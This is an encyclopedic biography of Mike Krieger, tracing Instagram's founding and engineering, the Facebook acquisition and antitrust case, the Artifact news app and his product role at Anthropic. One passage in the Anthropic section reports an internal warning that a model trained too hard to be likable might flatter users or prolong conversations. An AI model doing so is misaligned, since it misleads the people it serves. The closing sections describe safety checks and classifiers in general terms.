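# Mike Krieger: from Instagram co-founder to Anthropic Chief Product Officer

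## Stanford, Burbn and the building of Instagram, 2004–2012

Mike Krieger is a Brazilian-born software engineer who co-founded the photo-sharing app Instagram and later led product development at the AI company Anthropic. He moved from São Paulo to California in 2004 to study at Stanford University, worked for about a year and a half at the messaging company Meebo, and launched Instagram with Kevin Systrom in October 2010. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, and Krieger remained its chief technology officer until 2018. He and Systrom then built a news app, Artifact, which they launched in 2023 and announced in January 2024 that they would close. Krieger became Anthropic's first Chief Product Officer in May 2024 and moved to Anthropic Labs, its experimental products team, in January 2026. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, develops Claude, a family of AI models and the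 assistant that runs on them, and says its purpose is to make such systems safe.

### Student work at Stanford

Krieger studied Symbolic Systems at Stanford, a degree that combines computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology to study how minds and machines represent information and reason with it. He concentrated on human-computer interaction, the design of software around the people who use it. His speaker biography for a later conference talk, *How a Small Team Scales Instagram*, lists internships with Microsoft's PowerPoint team and at the software company Foxmarks, and a master's thesis on interfaces that help large numbers of people work together.

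In *Coordinating Tasks on the Commons*, Krieger, Stark and Klemmer (2009) studied how people create, assign and complete tasks on Wikipedia, where no manager hands out work. An editor who spots a problem can tag the article, and other editors can search for tagged articles to fix. In this qualitative study, editors reported that they relied less on the tags than on goals they had set themselves, their knowledge of a topic, and coming across something that needed fixing. Krieger and his co-authors then built WikiTasks, a tool connected to Wikipedia that let any editor propose tasks for the whole site. Each editor could pick a personal list from that common pool, much as editors said they already chose their own work.

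Krieger also took B.J. Fogg's class in persuasive technology, the study of how computers can change what people think and do. Fogg names Krieger among his former students. Krieger's project partner was Tristan Harris, who later worked on design ethics at Google and became a critic of apps that compete for attention. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, Harris (2017) recalled that the last class of the term dealt with ethical persuasion. The students considered what someone could do with a perfect profile of one person's mind that made it possible to persuade that person of anything.

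Harris also said that Krieger had used many of the techniques from the class in founding Instagram, and he mentioned its follower counts as one way it competed for attention. This recollection is more than a decade old and comes from a friend who was making a case against the industry. In *From Stanford to Startup*, Systrom and Krieger (2011) instead trace the app's design to a list of complaints about phone photos.

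### From Burbn to Instagram

After Stanford, Krieger joined Meebo as a user-experience designer and front-end engineer. He had little experience with servers and databases. Systrom had studied management science and engineering and had worked at Google. Both had gone through Stanford's Mayfield Fellows entrepreneurship program. Neither had a computer science degree.

Systrom had started Burbn as a side project. It ran in a phone's browser and let people check in at a place, make plans with friends and post pictures of what they were doing. In Pattern Breakers' *How Instagram Delighted 1 Billion Users....but Almost Didn't*, a podcast interview with both founders, Systrom said that about 80 people used it, including Krieger. Systrom raised about $500,000 on the understanding that he would find a technical co-founder, and Krieger became that co-founder.

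Systrom and Krieger differ on how long they then spent on Burbn. Systrom remembers telling Krieger on his first official day that they would have to drop it. In a 2026 interview with Every, *AI Makes Building Products Easy*, Krieger recalled almost a year on Burbn and then about three months on what became Instagram. Both accounts can be right if that year includes the time when Burbn was still Systrom's side project and the two were meeting in coffee shops at weekends.

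Krieger and Systrom also explain Burbn's failure differently. Krieger says their biggest mistake was to keep adding features instead of deleting them. When eight features did not make a good product, they hoped a ninth would. Systrom complained that friends loved the app but nobody else used it. In their 2011 talk, the founders described showing it to strangers in a busy bar and failing to get the idea across. These may well be the same fault, because only friends would sit through an explanation of eight features. In 2026 Krieger had Claude rebuild Burbn, which took about two hours.

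At Dogpatch Labs, a San Francisco workspace they shared with about 30 other startups, the two listed on a whiteboard what Burbn did well. They circled photos and cut nearly everything else, keeping the check-in as an optional label on a picture. Burbn's users told them the new app was terrible. The founders overrode these users, the only ones they had, although they have often advised others to put a product in front of people early and learn from the reaction. They reasoned that Burbn could not grow beyond those 80 people, and strangers' reactions were better evidence of whether an app could grow.

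They then listed the top five problems people had with mobile photos and chose three to solve. Phone pictures looked poor, so Instagram offered filters that changed their color and tone. Uploads were slow, so the app shrank each picture to fit the screen and began sending it while the user was still typing a caption. Systrom later pointed out that the transfer took as long as before, but it had usually finished by the time the user pressed the button. People also had to choose between Facebook, Twitter and other services, so Instagram let them post to several with one click.

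The two founders mostly agree on who built what. Systrom wrote the first filter on a trip to Mexico, after his girlfriend said she would not use the app because her photos looked worse than his friends'. Krieger recalled a week in which Systrom built the filters while he built the rest of the app, working until four in the morning and deciding details such as how location should work along the way. Systrom also came up with the name and pressed the button that released the app. By then they had spent about $60,000 of the money they had raised.

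### Keeping the service running

Instagram went live around midnight in San Francisco. The founders had picked the hour for a quiet start but had forgotten that it was daytime elsewhere, and people in Germany began signing up at once. *Sharding @ Instagram* (Krieger, 2012), a slide deck for a database users' group, puts the first day's total at 25,000 signups. Instagram was running on one rented server in Los Angeles, which was less powerful than Krieger's laptop.

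A missing icon caused Instagram's first outage. Browsers request a small icon from every website, and Instagram's site didn't have one. The founders had set the server to e-mail them whenever someone requested a missing file, so every visit produced an e-mail, and the volume of mail brought the server down. The app ran on the same machine and stopped working too. Adam D'Angelo, a former CTO of Facebook whom Systrom had met at a college party, spent half an hour on the phone telling them how to recover. Krieger woke friends at eight in the morning to ask what error messages meant, and gave them beer in return.

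Within days the founders began moving the service to Amazon's cloud, which rents out computers by the hour. Krieger compared the work to replacing every part of a car while driving it at 100 miles an hour. He used to joke that Instagram was always two weeks from falling apart until Amazon introduced a new service that kept it alive (Fortune, 2015).

Instagram's user base grew much faster than its staff. The service had a little under four million users in May 2011 and more than 30 million in April 2012. High Scalability's *Instagram Architecture* lists three engineers at 14 million users, and Krieger's speaker biography lists two infrastructure engineers at 30 million.

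A team this small could manage this partly because Amazon stored the photos and maintained the hardware, and partly because the engineers chose familiar tools and put off complicated work until it was unavoidable. A conventional database program, PostgreSQL, held the permanent records of users, photos and likes, and faster programs that work from memory held the feeds and temporary copies. At first one database held all the records. A database slows down badly once the data it needs no longer fits in memory, and the largest machine that Amazon rented out had 68 gigabytes of memory. Because the photo records kept growing, the engineers moved them into a separate database. Some months later that database alone passed 60 gigabytes, so the engineers had to split the records across several machines, a technique called sharding. Krieger wrote in his slides that the team had hoped "surely we'll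 have hired someone experienced before we actually need to shard", but they had not hired anyone like that by then.

The engineers divided the data into far more pieces, called logical shards, than they had machines. Suppose there are eight shards and two machines. The software divides a user's number by eight, and the remainder determines which shard holds that user's photos. Machine A holds shards 0 to 3 and machine B holds 4 to 7. When the machines fill up, the engineers copy shards 2 and 3 to a third machine and 6 and 7 to a fourth, then update the list of shard locations, so every user stays in the same shard. Instagram created several thousand logical shards at the start so that it could keep adding machines for a long time.

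### Numbering photos across many databases

A single database automatically numbers new records 1, 2, 3 and so on, but after sharding, several databases counting separately would give different photos the same number. A post on Instagram's engineering blog in September 2011 described the team's solution. They wanted numbers that sorted by time and fitted into 64 bits (64 binary digits, a size that computers handle efficiently), and a system that added as few new components as possible. Random identifiers were too long, and many could not be sorted by time. Twitter had a good system called Snowflake, but it ran as a separate service that Instagram would have to maintain. Instagram's engineers borrowed the idea and had each database generate its own numbers by combining three values.

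| Part of the number | Bits | What fits | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds since a fixed starting date | 41 | about 70 years | 1,387,263,000 |
| Logical shard | 13 | 8,192 shards | 1,341 |
| Sequence counter | 10 | 1,024 values | 905 |

The example is a photo posted on September 9, 2011 by user 31,341, at a time when there are 2,000 logical shards. Dividing 31,341 by 2,000 leaves a remainder of 1,341, which is the shard. The shard's own counter has reached 5,001, and dividing that by 1,024 leaves 905. To put the three values side by side, the database moves the time 23 binary places to the left, which means multiplying it by 2²³ (8,388,608). It moves the shard 10 places, multiplying by 2¹⁰ (1,024), and then adds everything up:

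1,387,263,000 × 8,388,608 + 1,341 × 1,024 + 905 = 11,637,205,501,278,089

The leftmost places hold the time, so a photo from a later millisecond gets a larger number, whatever its shard. Two photos from the same millisecond have different shard numbers or, if they share a shard, different sequence numbers, unless that shard issues more than 1,024 numbers in the millisecond. The software can identify a photo's shard from its number alone.

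The post has two errors, neither of which affects how the scheme works. It says that 41 bits give 41 years of IDs, when they give about 70. It also puts the starting date at January 1, 2011, which would make the time in the example about 21.7 billion milliseconds. A reader in the Hacker News thread *Sharding and IDs at Instagram* (2011) noticed that the published figure instead matched August 24, the date in the post's code.

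Other readers had more serious objections. One called it a mistake to build the shard into a photo's permanent number, since that ties the numbering to the current database layout. Another replied that whole logical shards can move between machines, which answers most of the objection but doesn't help if Instagram wanted to split a single shard. The post's author conceded that the scheme also depends on clocks never running backward, but said the worst outcome was a rejected duplicate, after which the system could try again. By April 2012 Instagram had generated hundreds of millions of numbers this way without trouble, according to Krieger's slides.

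The blog's copy of the post is unsigned, but Krieger almost certainly wrote it. In the thread, the author answers to "Mike", says he used to work at Meebo and thanks a fellow Brazilian in Portuguese. Krieger's 2012 slides contain the same code, and he signed a companion post, *Handling Growth with Postgres*.

### The sale to Facebook

On April 9, 2012, Facebook (2012) announced that it would buy Instagram for about $1 billion in cash and shares. Instagram had 13 employees. Delevett (2012) noted that Krieger had held only one full-time job before Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, promised to build and grow Instagram independently and to keep features such as posting to rival networks. The FTC (2012), the US competition regulator, voted 5–0 to close its review without action, but it sued over the purchase eight years later.

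Preimesberger (2012) reported in *Facebook Closes Devalued Instagram Acquisition* that the terms of the deal were $300 million in cash and 23 million Facebook shares. The headline price valued those shares at about $30 each. Facebook went public in May at $38 a share, but its stock fell by more than half before the deal closed.

Facebook's quarterly filing, which VentureBeat quoted, gave a purchase price of $521 million, covering the cash and about 12 million shares for Instagram's outside investors. The other 11 million or so shares went to Instagram's employees and were worth $194 million, according to The Next Web, which cited the same filing. With the shares valued at about $18 each, the total was $715 million. The employees' shares, including the founders', vested over three years, so Krieger had to stay at Facebook to collect all of his.

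## Facebook, the 2018 departure and Artifact, 2012–2024

Krieger stayed at Facebook as Instagram's chief technology officer for six years after the sale. By June 2018, Instagram had a billion monthly users, and its engineering team had grown from a handful of people to more than 450. His work had shifted from keeping a single rented server running overnight to deciding how much Instagram should build itself and how much it should take from Facebook, which had already solved many of the same problems.

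### Ranking the feed

Instagram's main feed originally showed the newest posts first. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger About Artifact*, a 2023 conversation with the technology analyst Ben Thompson, Krieger explained the problem with this order. A friend might post one photo at eight in the evening, and by the next morning it would be buried under fifty newer posts from brands and influencers, who had staff to help them post. Some users wanted no ranking at all, but Krieger thought the feed already ranked posts by time, and he saw no reason to think that was the best way to find what friends had posted.

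Instagram's engineers first tried machine learning on the Explore page, where people browse posts beyond their own feed, using people's past behavior to estimate which posts they would want to see. Systrom was against it. He expected "a bunch of hocus-pocus that won't work", or something that worked without anyone quite understanding what it did. The engineers ran an A/B test, comparing users who got the new version with users who kept the old one. Facebook's testing tool displayed no result, so Krieger thought it had broken, and the team filed a bug report. Facebook's engineers replied that the improvement was over 200 percent, too large to fit on the chart. Krieger didn't say what the chart measured, but it was probably some form of usage. If so, the result is good evidence that people used the page more and weaker evidence that they were better off. Systrom said that both the numbers and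 the quality of the posts changed his mind.

Instagram began ranking its main feed in 2016. Krieger's team asked Facebook's feed engineers whether Instagram could connect to their system. They advised against it because the system contained so much Facebook-specific code that connecting the two would take two years. Instead, a team in New York built a separate system in three or four months. Facebook's engineers told them how they had solved each problem and what they wished they had known at the start.

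Krieger contrasted this with "second-system syndrome", in which engineers who have learned from one system try to rewrite it perfectly, and the rewrite drags on for years. Instagram's engineers were building their first ranking system, so they could keep it small and ask the team next door about the mistakes. He described this as going from 0.5 to 1 instead of from zero to one.

Instagram introduced advertising in stages. Staff inserted the first ads by hand for a couple of months, then ran a small set through an automated system, and later moved to a full auction in which advertisers compete for places in the feed. Krieger's rule was "Do the simple thing first". Instagram had also followed it with its database, putting off splitting it until the database ran out of memory.

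Many users hated the ranked feed when it arrived. Krieger thinks Instagram could have explained better that the aim, at least initially, was to bring friends' posts back into view.

### The resignations

On September 24, 2018, Systrom and Krieger announced that they were resigning and would leave within weeks. They said publicly that they wanted time off to explore their curiosity and creativity again, and mentioned no quarrel with Facebook.

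Krieger's later remarks fit that explanation. He told Stratechery that he loves seeing things through from the beginning, and that investing in other people's companies had not satisfied him. This explains why he started another company, but not why he left Instagram when he did.

In the same interview, Systrom recalled "so many fights" inside Facebook over whether Instagram had succeeded because of Facebook or in spite of it. He thought the truth was somewhere in the middle. He said that being part of Facebook had let Instagram skip five to seven years of development, and that Facebook's advertising system worked very well once Instagram had connected to it. He added that selling the company had left him free to leave it, while some chief executives he knew were still stuck in companies they had founded fifteen years earlier.

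Two years later, Systrom gave a much harsher account under oath. The FTC had let the purchase through in 2012, but in December 2020 it sued Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), alleging that the company had illegally kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and the messaging app WhatsApp. Systrom testified as an FTC witness for more than six hours in April 2025. According to Fortune's *Facebook believed Instagram was a threat to its growth* (2025), he said that Mark Zuckerberg held back investment because "he believed we were a threat to their growth".

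Systrom supported this by comparing staff numbers, according to Storyboard18's *Instagram co-founder testifies Zuckerberg feared app's success, leading to resource starvation* (2025). When Instagram had a billion users, about 40 percent as many as Facebook, it had 1,000 employees and Facebook had 35,000. The comparison probably overstates the neglect, since some of Facebook's staff worked on advertising and other systems that Instagram also used.

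His two accounts are compatible. In 2023, when he was promoting a new app, he mostly praised the technical head start and the advertising system. He was talking about staff and investment in 2025, when he gave evidence for one side of a lawsuit.

The FTC also used his testimony to describe an earlier conflict. In 2012 Zuckerberg had promised to keep features such as posting to rival networks. According to *Federal Trade Commission’s Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025), he later made Instagram remove the images from posts that its users sent to Twitter, which caused "an uproar". Twitter had by then cut Instagram off from its tools for connecting with other users, in retaliation for a similar move by Facebook. People could still post from Instagram to Twitter, but because Instagram was a photo app, removing the images left little of what Zuckerberg had promised.

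### Meta's reply

Zuckerberg told the court he had "absolutely not" wanted to stop making Instagram good, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Accuses FTC Expert of Bias on Final Trial Day*. He said he had hoped to multiply Instagram's users by ten and had multiplied them by a hundred by 2018. The hundredfold figure looks too high. Instagram had more than 30 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it, so growth to a billion was roughly a thirtyfold increase, still three times what he had hoped for.

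Alex Schultz, Meta's chief marketing officer, answered the charge about resources more directly. He testified that for the first three to four years Systrom got pretty much "everything he wanted". He also said that Systrom had shown no interest in the changes Facebook's growth team suggested, and wanted the team back only after it had pulled away from Instagram. Feiner, who had reported Systrom's description of a contentious relationship with Zuckerberg in *Instagram co-founder* for The Verge, also covered Schultz's testimony.

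Both men agreed that Facebook's growth staff had pulled back from Instagram, but they disagreed about which side had undervalued the other. Schultz's defense covers only the period up to about 2016, so it leaves out the two years before the founders resigned, when a dispute over resources would matter most for explaining why they left.

Nobody can say how large Instagram would have become on its own. In May 2018 Meta estimated 300 to 400 million monthly users, which would mean that Facebook's ownership had more than doubled its size. Yet in the same year Schultz wrote that most of Instagram's growth came from outside forces and how well the product suited its users. The FTC cited the estimate to show that Instagram would have been a serious competitor, and Schultz's message to show that it hadn't needed Facebook's help. The two documents are hard to reconcile, and Meta had an interest in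 making its own contribution look large.

Krieger resigned on the same day as Systrom and had worked beside him throughout, so he may well have shared the complaint. But it was Systrom who accused Zuckerberg. When Krieger spoke about Facebook in 2023, he discussed engineering and was mostly appreciative. Systrom's testimony is therefore good evidence of why he left, but only indirect evidence of why Krieger did.

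### The ruling and the appeal

On November 18, 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta. Under US law, a company illegally monopolizes a market if it holds monopoly power there and keeps it by means other than fair competition. Boasberg's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) decided the case on monopoly power alone.

The FTC had argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, in a market for "personal social networking". Boasberg found that they also compete with TikTok and YouTube, and that Meta has no monopoly in a market that includes those two. He noted that Americans spend only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content. They spend most of their time on Instagram watching Reels, short videos that software selects from accounts they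 don't follow.

This is very different from the purpose Krieger gave for ranking the feed. He had left before Meta added Reels in 2020 to compete with TikTok, but his team had got Instagram's users accustomed to a feed ordered by software, which made it easier to add strangers' posts.

Boasberg also required the FTC to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, because the statute lets the agency seek an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Meta's power in 2012 and 2014 did not matter, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted in its summary of the decision. Meta therefore won without a finding that Systrom was wrong, and Boasberg never ruled on whether Zuckerberg had bought Instagram to remove a rival or had denied it resources afterwards.

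The FTC gave notice of an appeal in January 2026. Its main argument was that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case came to trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). The difference matters because TikTok grew so much in the more than four years between those dates. Meta asked the appeals court in August to uphold the ruling (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in October, when the FTC again urged the court to revive its case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

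### Grants and a Covid tracker

While still at Instagram, Krieger began giving money away through GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In April 2015 he and his wife, Kaitlyn Trigger, committed $750,000 over two years. Ninety percent was for grants identified and recommended by the Open Philanthropy Project, a GiveWell program that looked beyond the organization's usual charities. The partnership let the couple fund the program's choices instead of researching their own.

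Krieger and Systrom's first joint project after Facebook was Rt.live, which they launched on April 18, 2020. It tracked how fast Covid-19 was spreading in each US state. The name refers to Rt, the average number of people one infected person infects at a given time. An outbreak grows when Rt is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Krieger said he and Systrom judged their Covid projects by whether they were useful to people making decisions, not by how many people used them.

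### Artifact's recommender

Krieger and Systrom began work on a news app in about 2021. They registered their company, Nokto, Inc., in California in March 2022, and launched the app, Artifact, on January 31, 2023, with a waiting list that grew to about 160,000 people. They opened it to everyone on February 22. Krieger told Stratechery that he and Systrom, who were not researchers, looked for technology that was just becoming usable and tried to build a practical product with it. He hoped Artifact would be the last company they founded.

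Artifact relied on a recommender system, software that predicts which items a person will want and ranks them accordingly. Its founders had studied Toutiao, a very successful Chinese news app from ByteDance, which later made TikTok. Readers did not need to follow anyone, because the software learned what to show them from what they read.

Artifact had little data on new readers, which engineers call the cold start problem. It began with their approximate location and the interests they chose when they signed up. It then compared their early reading with that of existing readers and grouped them with people who had similar tastes. If someone read about interior design, for example, the software might add architecture and recipes, because other people who liked interior design often liked those too. Systrom said a bad guess did little harm, because the reader ignored the recipe and the software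 learned from that.

The app took much longer to learn more specific tastes. Systrom estimated that it needed 100 to 1,000 article reads to identify something as specific as his own interest in Japanese architecture. For a person who opened ten articles a day, that would take 10 to 100 days. After about a year and a half of use, the app had learned which Formula 1 drivers and teams Krieger cared about. Thompson found it of little use in his first week and increasingly useful after that, which is roughly consistent with Systrom's estimate.

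A new article had a cold start of its own, because nobody had read it yet. Systrom explained how Artifact dealt with this in its push notifications, the alerts that appear on a phone's screen:

1. The system sent an alert about the article to a small number of people.
2. It recorded how many tapped on the alert, and how many of those went on to read the article.
3. If enough people did, it sent the alert to a larger group and measured again.
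4. It repeated this for as long as the results held up, while other articles competed for the same place.

The staff watched this contest on a display they called The Board and often failed to predict the winners. One winner was an article about a new USB hub with twelve functions. Systrom compared the method to TikTok's, which shows a video to a few people first and to a large audience only if they like it. The method needs many readers because most tests fail, and each failed test shows some readers an article they don't like.

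The founders could not perfect Artifact in private because, according to Systrom, its software only worked with hundreds of thousands of people using it, whereas Instagram's filters had worked for the very first user. Before the launch they had about 500 testers, many of them close friends. Systrom thought they had released it six months too late. Even the waiting list was smaller than the audience he said the software needed, so the first members of the public probably saw Artifact at its worst.

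Krieger watched whether new readers stayed and what brought back those who had left. Some returned after weeks or months and found a better feed, because the software had learned from similar readers while they were away. He said that the number of articles someone tapped on was a poor measure of success, and that he wanted to know whether people got value from the app over a long period.

Artifact borrowed some of the methods that social networks use to keep people coming back, including streaks, which counted how many days in a row someone had read an article. Thompson called this the stupidest idea ever and admitted that he kept tapping to maintain his streak. Systrom conceded that streaks can feel "extractive" in a social network, but defended them in Artifact because its recommendations improved only if people read regularly. That is true, but a company that only wanted more daily users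 would have built the same feature.

### Summaries and headlines

Artifact also used language models, AI systems that generate text, to summarize articles. In June 2023 it began using them to rewrite headlines that readers flagged as clickbait. In July the app began reading articles aloud in synthetic voices, including imitations of Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow.

Clickbait is a particular problem for recommendation software. Thompson complained about headlines that contain a question but not the answer. He wanted the answer, but he knew that tapping would make the software show him more such headlines. Systrom replied that people will start producing content to suit whatever engineers set the software to maximize. On TikTok, for example, some creators cut their videos so that the end runs straight into the beginning, because repeat views make a video look popular.

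Measuring whether people read an article after tapping on it helps show whether they are interested, but someone searching a long page for one withheld fact can look interested too. Rewriting the headline to include that fact addresses the problem before anyone taps, and those who still tap probably want the article. But Artifact was putting its own words on a publisher's work, and if the model got the story wrong, the headline would mislead people under the publisher's name.

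Summaries also raised the worry that people would read them and never visit the publisher. Systrom said that Artifact was not trying to replace publishers and that a model could not simply repeat original reporting. But he was enthralled by the idea of generating text for a single reader on exactly the subject that person cared about. Krieger was more attached to human writers. He said he kept going back to particular people for their personality and perspective, which he thought were very hard to replace. He wanted summaries to lead readers to those writers, and saw a place for machine-written text mainly in local news and niche subjects where paying a person was not economical.

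### The closure and the sale to Yahoo

During 2023 Artifact became more of a social network. It added comments in the spring, and in September it let people post their own links, images and text. Systrom had planned something like this from the start. He believed that a social network has to prove itself as a useful tool first and add social features as it grows.

Artifact didn't grow enough, and on January 12, 2024, less than a year after the launch, Systrom announced that it would close because the market opportunity was too small to justify further investment. He had told Stratechery the previous year that far more people like to read than the technology industry assumes. Even if he was right, he may have overestimated how many of them wanted a separate app for it.

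Krieger thought even the team's seven people were too many for the early stage. He said four might have been better because the idea was still changing from week to week. Some engineers who had done excellent work at Instagram were also used to longer cycles and a more settled product.

Yahoo announced in April 2024 that it was buying Artifact for its technology, not to run a second news app. In June it released a new version of Yahoo News built on Artifact's software. The recommender probably suited Yahoo better than a startup because it could learn from the reading habits of Yahoo's large existing audience. Krieger had announced in May that he was joining Anthropic.

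## Chief Product Officer at Anthropic, May 2024 to January 2026

Anthropic announced Krieger's appointment on May 15, 2024. NBC Washington reported that he would oversee product engineering, product management and product design. The company had released its Claude 3 models in March, and its iPhone app and first plan for businesses earlier in May.

### Recruitment

Joel Lewenstein, Anthropic's head of design, brought Krieger to the company. The two had built their first iPhone app together as Stanford students. After closing Artifact, Krieger didn't want to start another company, but he wasn't sure he knew how to do anything else. Lewenstein asked whether he would consider joining one. Krieger recalled in a September 2024 interview for the podcast Decoder (transcript in The Verge, *Anthropic’s Mike Krieger wants to build AI products*) that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called him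 the eighth co-founder the company had never had.

His explanation for taking the job shifted a little over time. In 2024 he mostly talked about the work, saying that Anthropic had a strong research team, hardly any products and a great deal to build. In mid-2025 he told Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management, that his strongest reason was the chance to nudge AI towards a good outcome, since his children would grow up with it. But he had already told The Verge that if he was going to work on AI, he wanted to do it at a company that had treated the risks as important from its founding.

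The product and engineering organization had about 30 people when Krieger arrived, according to Sources' *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*. By September 2024, product had just over 100 of Anthropic's 700 or so employees. Krieger compared the company to a crab with one enormous claw, which was research. He hoped Claude would make his team productive enough that he would not have to double it. He thought Instagram's engineers, about 500 by the time he left, had almost certainly been no more productive than 250 would have been.

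He also found that Anthropic's staff wrote documents about almost everything. When he asked why nobody had built a feature, colleagues would point him to a document from two months earlier. He pushed teams to build and test a prototype instead of continuing the debate. For difficult tradeoffs, such as making the next model very good at one thing and only fairly good at another, he had people sign a short note on how they would know if they were wrong and when they would revisit the decision.

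### Four releases and who began them

Other people started the best-known products of Krieger's first year. Several came from Anthropic Labs, a small team that the company set up just after he joined and that was then part of his product organization. Labs placed designers and engineers with researchers so that they could build prototypes before the research was finished.

Anthropic released Artifacts on June 20, 2024. The feature opens a panel beside the conversation where Claude can put a document, a drawing or a small working program, and is unrelated to the news app Artifact. Alex Tamkin, a research scientist, built the first prototype, according to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, and the project took about three months. Work therefore probably began before Krieger arrived, although his teams finished and released the feature.

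Computer use followed as a public test version on October 22, 2024. A program sends Claude a picture of the screen, Claude replies with an action such as clicking a certain position, and the program carries it out and sends a new picture. The first version completed only about 15 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work on which people complete more than 70 percent. *Sources* credits Labs with the product, but it depended on researchers who had trained the model to navigate a screen.

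On November 25, 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Krieger credits it entirely to two engineers, Justin Spahr-Summers and David Soria Parra. Anthropic had been writing every connection between Claude and another service from scratch. Connecting three AI assistants to ten services this way takes 30 separate connections. With a shared standard, each assistant and each service needs only one, for a total of 13.

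Krieger told Rachitsky that Anthropic gave the standard away because the company was a challenger and few developers would build connections for Claude alone. But developers might build connections that also worked with ChatGPT and Gemini, and Claude would benefit too. He expected more from MCP than from computer use, which he said had many limitations.

Boris Cherny, an engineer who had worked at Instagram, started Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. He joined Anthropic in September 2024, and nobody told him to build a coding product, according to Newton. Twenty percent of Anthropic's engineers started using Claude Code the day he released it internally. Anthropic released it to the public as a research preview on February 24, 2025. It had 100,000 users within a week, Krieger said in The Verge's *Anthropic's plan to win the AI race*. The full release came on May 22.

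Claude Code changed how Krieger thought about hiring. He had thought his main problem was too few people. He still wanted more people, but came to believe that having a couple of engineers who behaved like founders mattered more, if he gave them the right design and product support. Providing that support was probably his own main part in these products. He ran the organization that got them to users and, for a time, the team where several of them began.

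Krieger concentrated on coding and on work that people could delegate, and spent much of his first year with banks, insurers and startups that built on Claude. Many people had expected the co-founder of Instagram to build a mass-market app that could beat ChatGPT, but he thought a consumer hit was largely luck and that it would be unwise to plan a whole strategy around finding one.

### Product managers beside researchers

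Krieger placed some product managers with the researchers who trained the models and others with the teams that designed the apps. He found that almost all the benefit came from the first group. He argued that any company could buy access to Claude and build an app around it, but only Anthropic could change the model to suit the product. With the Claude 4 models, for example, product staff worked on a new version of Artifacts with the team that taught Claude specific skills during its later training.

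*Anthropic's CPO on what comes next*, a Lenny's Newsletter summary of Rachitsky's interview, says that this arrangement produces ten times the impact. Krieger gave examples but no such figure when he described it, and the claim rests on his judgment as a manager.

Figures for the share of code that AI wrote have a similar problem. Rachitsky put it at 90 percent, citing an Anthropic engineering lead. Krieger said that Claude Code had produced over half of the company's pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, and probably more than 70 percent by then. For Claude Code's own software he guessed at least 95 percent, but said he would have to check.

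Anthropic's engineers were producing far more code, and the delays moved to other stages of development. The merge queue, where each change waits before it joins the shared code and goes into use, could not handle the volume, and engineers had to redesign it. Earlier in the process, the bottleneck was deciding what to build and getting people to agree on it. Krieger was trying to write just enough strategy for teams to start work on their own, and he admitted he hadn't got that right yet.

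The Claude Code team also changed how it checked code. At first it read every proposed change line by line. As the changes grew too large for most people to review, the team had a second Claude check them while a person tested whether the result worked. Krieger said this had gone well so far, but he could imagine it leading to software that neither people nor Claude could maintain.

His view of how fast AI would improve also changed. In 2024 he told The Verge that everything in research and engineering takes longer than people think. A year later he said in an interview that he took short timelines much more seriously. His example was SWE-bench, a test of coding ability. When Claude's score was about 50 percent, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted it would reach roughly 90 percent by the end of 2025. By the time of the interview, it had reached 72 percent. The prediction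 was somewhat early, since Anthropic's best model that year, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 81 percent.

### Safety checks and Claude's personality

Krieger says he likes to ship quickly and that safety work at Anthropic sometimes makes him wait. In his second week, researchers found that strengthening one pattern inside a model could make it describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put this version online about 24 hours after someone suggested it. In that time, staff ran safety tests and, because people have died by suicide at the bridge, checked that the model would not steer anyone towards suicide.

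The sharing feature for Artifacts took longer. It was Anthropic's first feature that let people publish content, and the company had not decided how bad posts would be reported or taken down. Krieger's team delayed the launch by a week and a half to work this out. It is a little surprising that he was ready to launch without a process for this, since he had dealt with the same problem at Instagram for years.

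He said the schedule for a new model has to leave time for the steps in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between the day the model is ready and the day it comes out. After that, the company relies on several layers of protection: the model's training, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, and a trust and safety team that looks for abuse. Anthropic's head of trust and safety compared these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

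A model's personality also complicates decisions. In Decagon's *Mike Krieger & Jesse Zhang* (2025), an onstage conversation, Krieger said Anthropic's two main lines of research were Claude's character and long tasks. Customers liked Claude's friendly voice, but he told Rachitsky about an internal post warning that training Claude too hard to be likable would be very dangerous, because Claude might then flatter people or drag out conversations.

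Users also become attached to particular models, which makes those models harder to replace. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the underlying files of every model it had released for at least as long as the company exists. According to The Decoder, it later made an exception to its usual retirement practice for Claude Opus 3, partly because the model was popular. This is evidence that attachment slows the withdrawal of old models, but there is less reason to think it delayed new ones.

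### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 is a good test of what Krieger had said about releases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), and earlier Claude models were at ASL-2. A model needs ASL-3 protection if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With Opus 4, Anthropic could not clearly rule this out for the first time, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution, though it had not established that the model could provide such help.

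In one of the tests behind this decision, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet, according to Anthropic's system card, its published report on the model's testing.

ASL-3 requires protections against misuse and theft of the model. To make misuse harder, Anthropic ran separate AI classifiers that checked questions and answers in real time and blocked dangerous ones about these weapons. It also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. To make theft harder, Anthropic required at least two people to approve access to the model's files and limited how quickly data could leave the systems that held them. The files are very large, so copying them at that speed would take a long time and staff would have a better chance of noticing.

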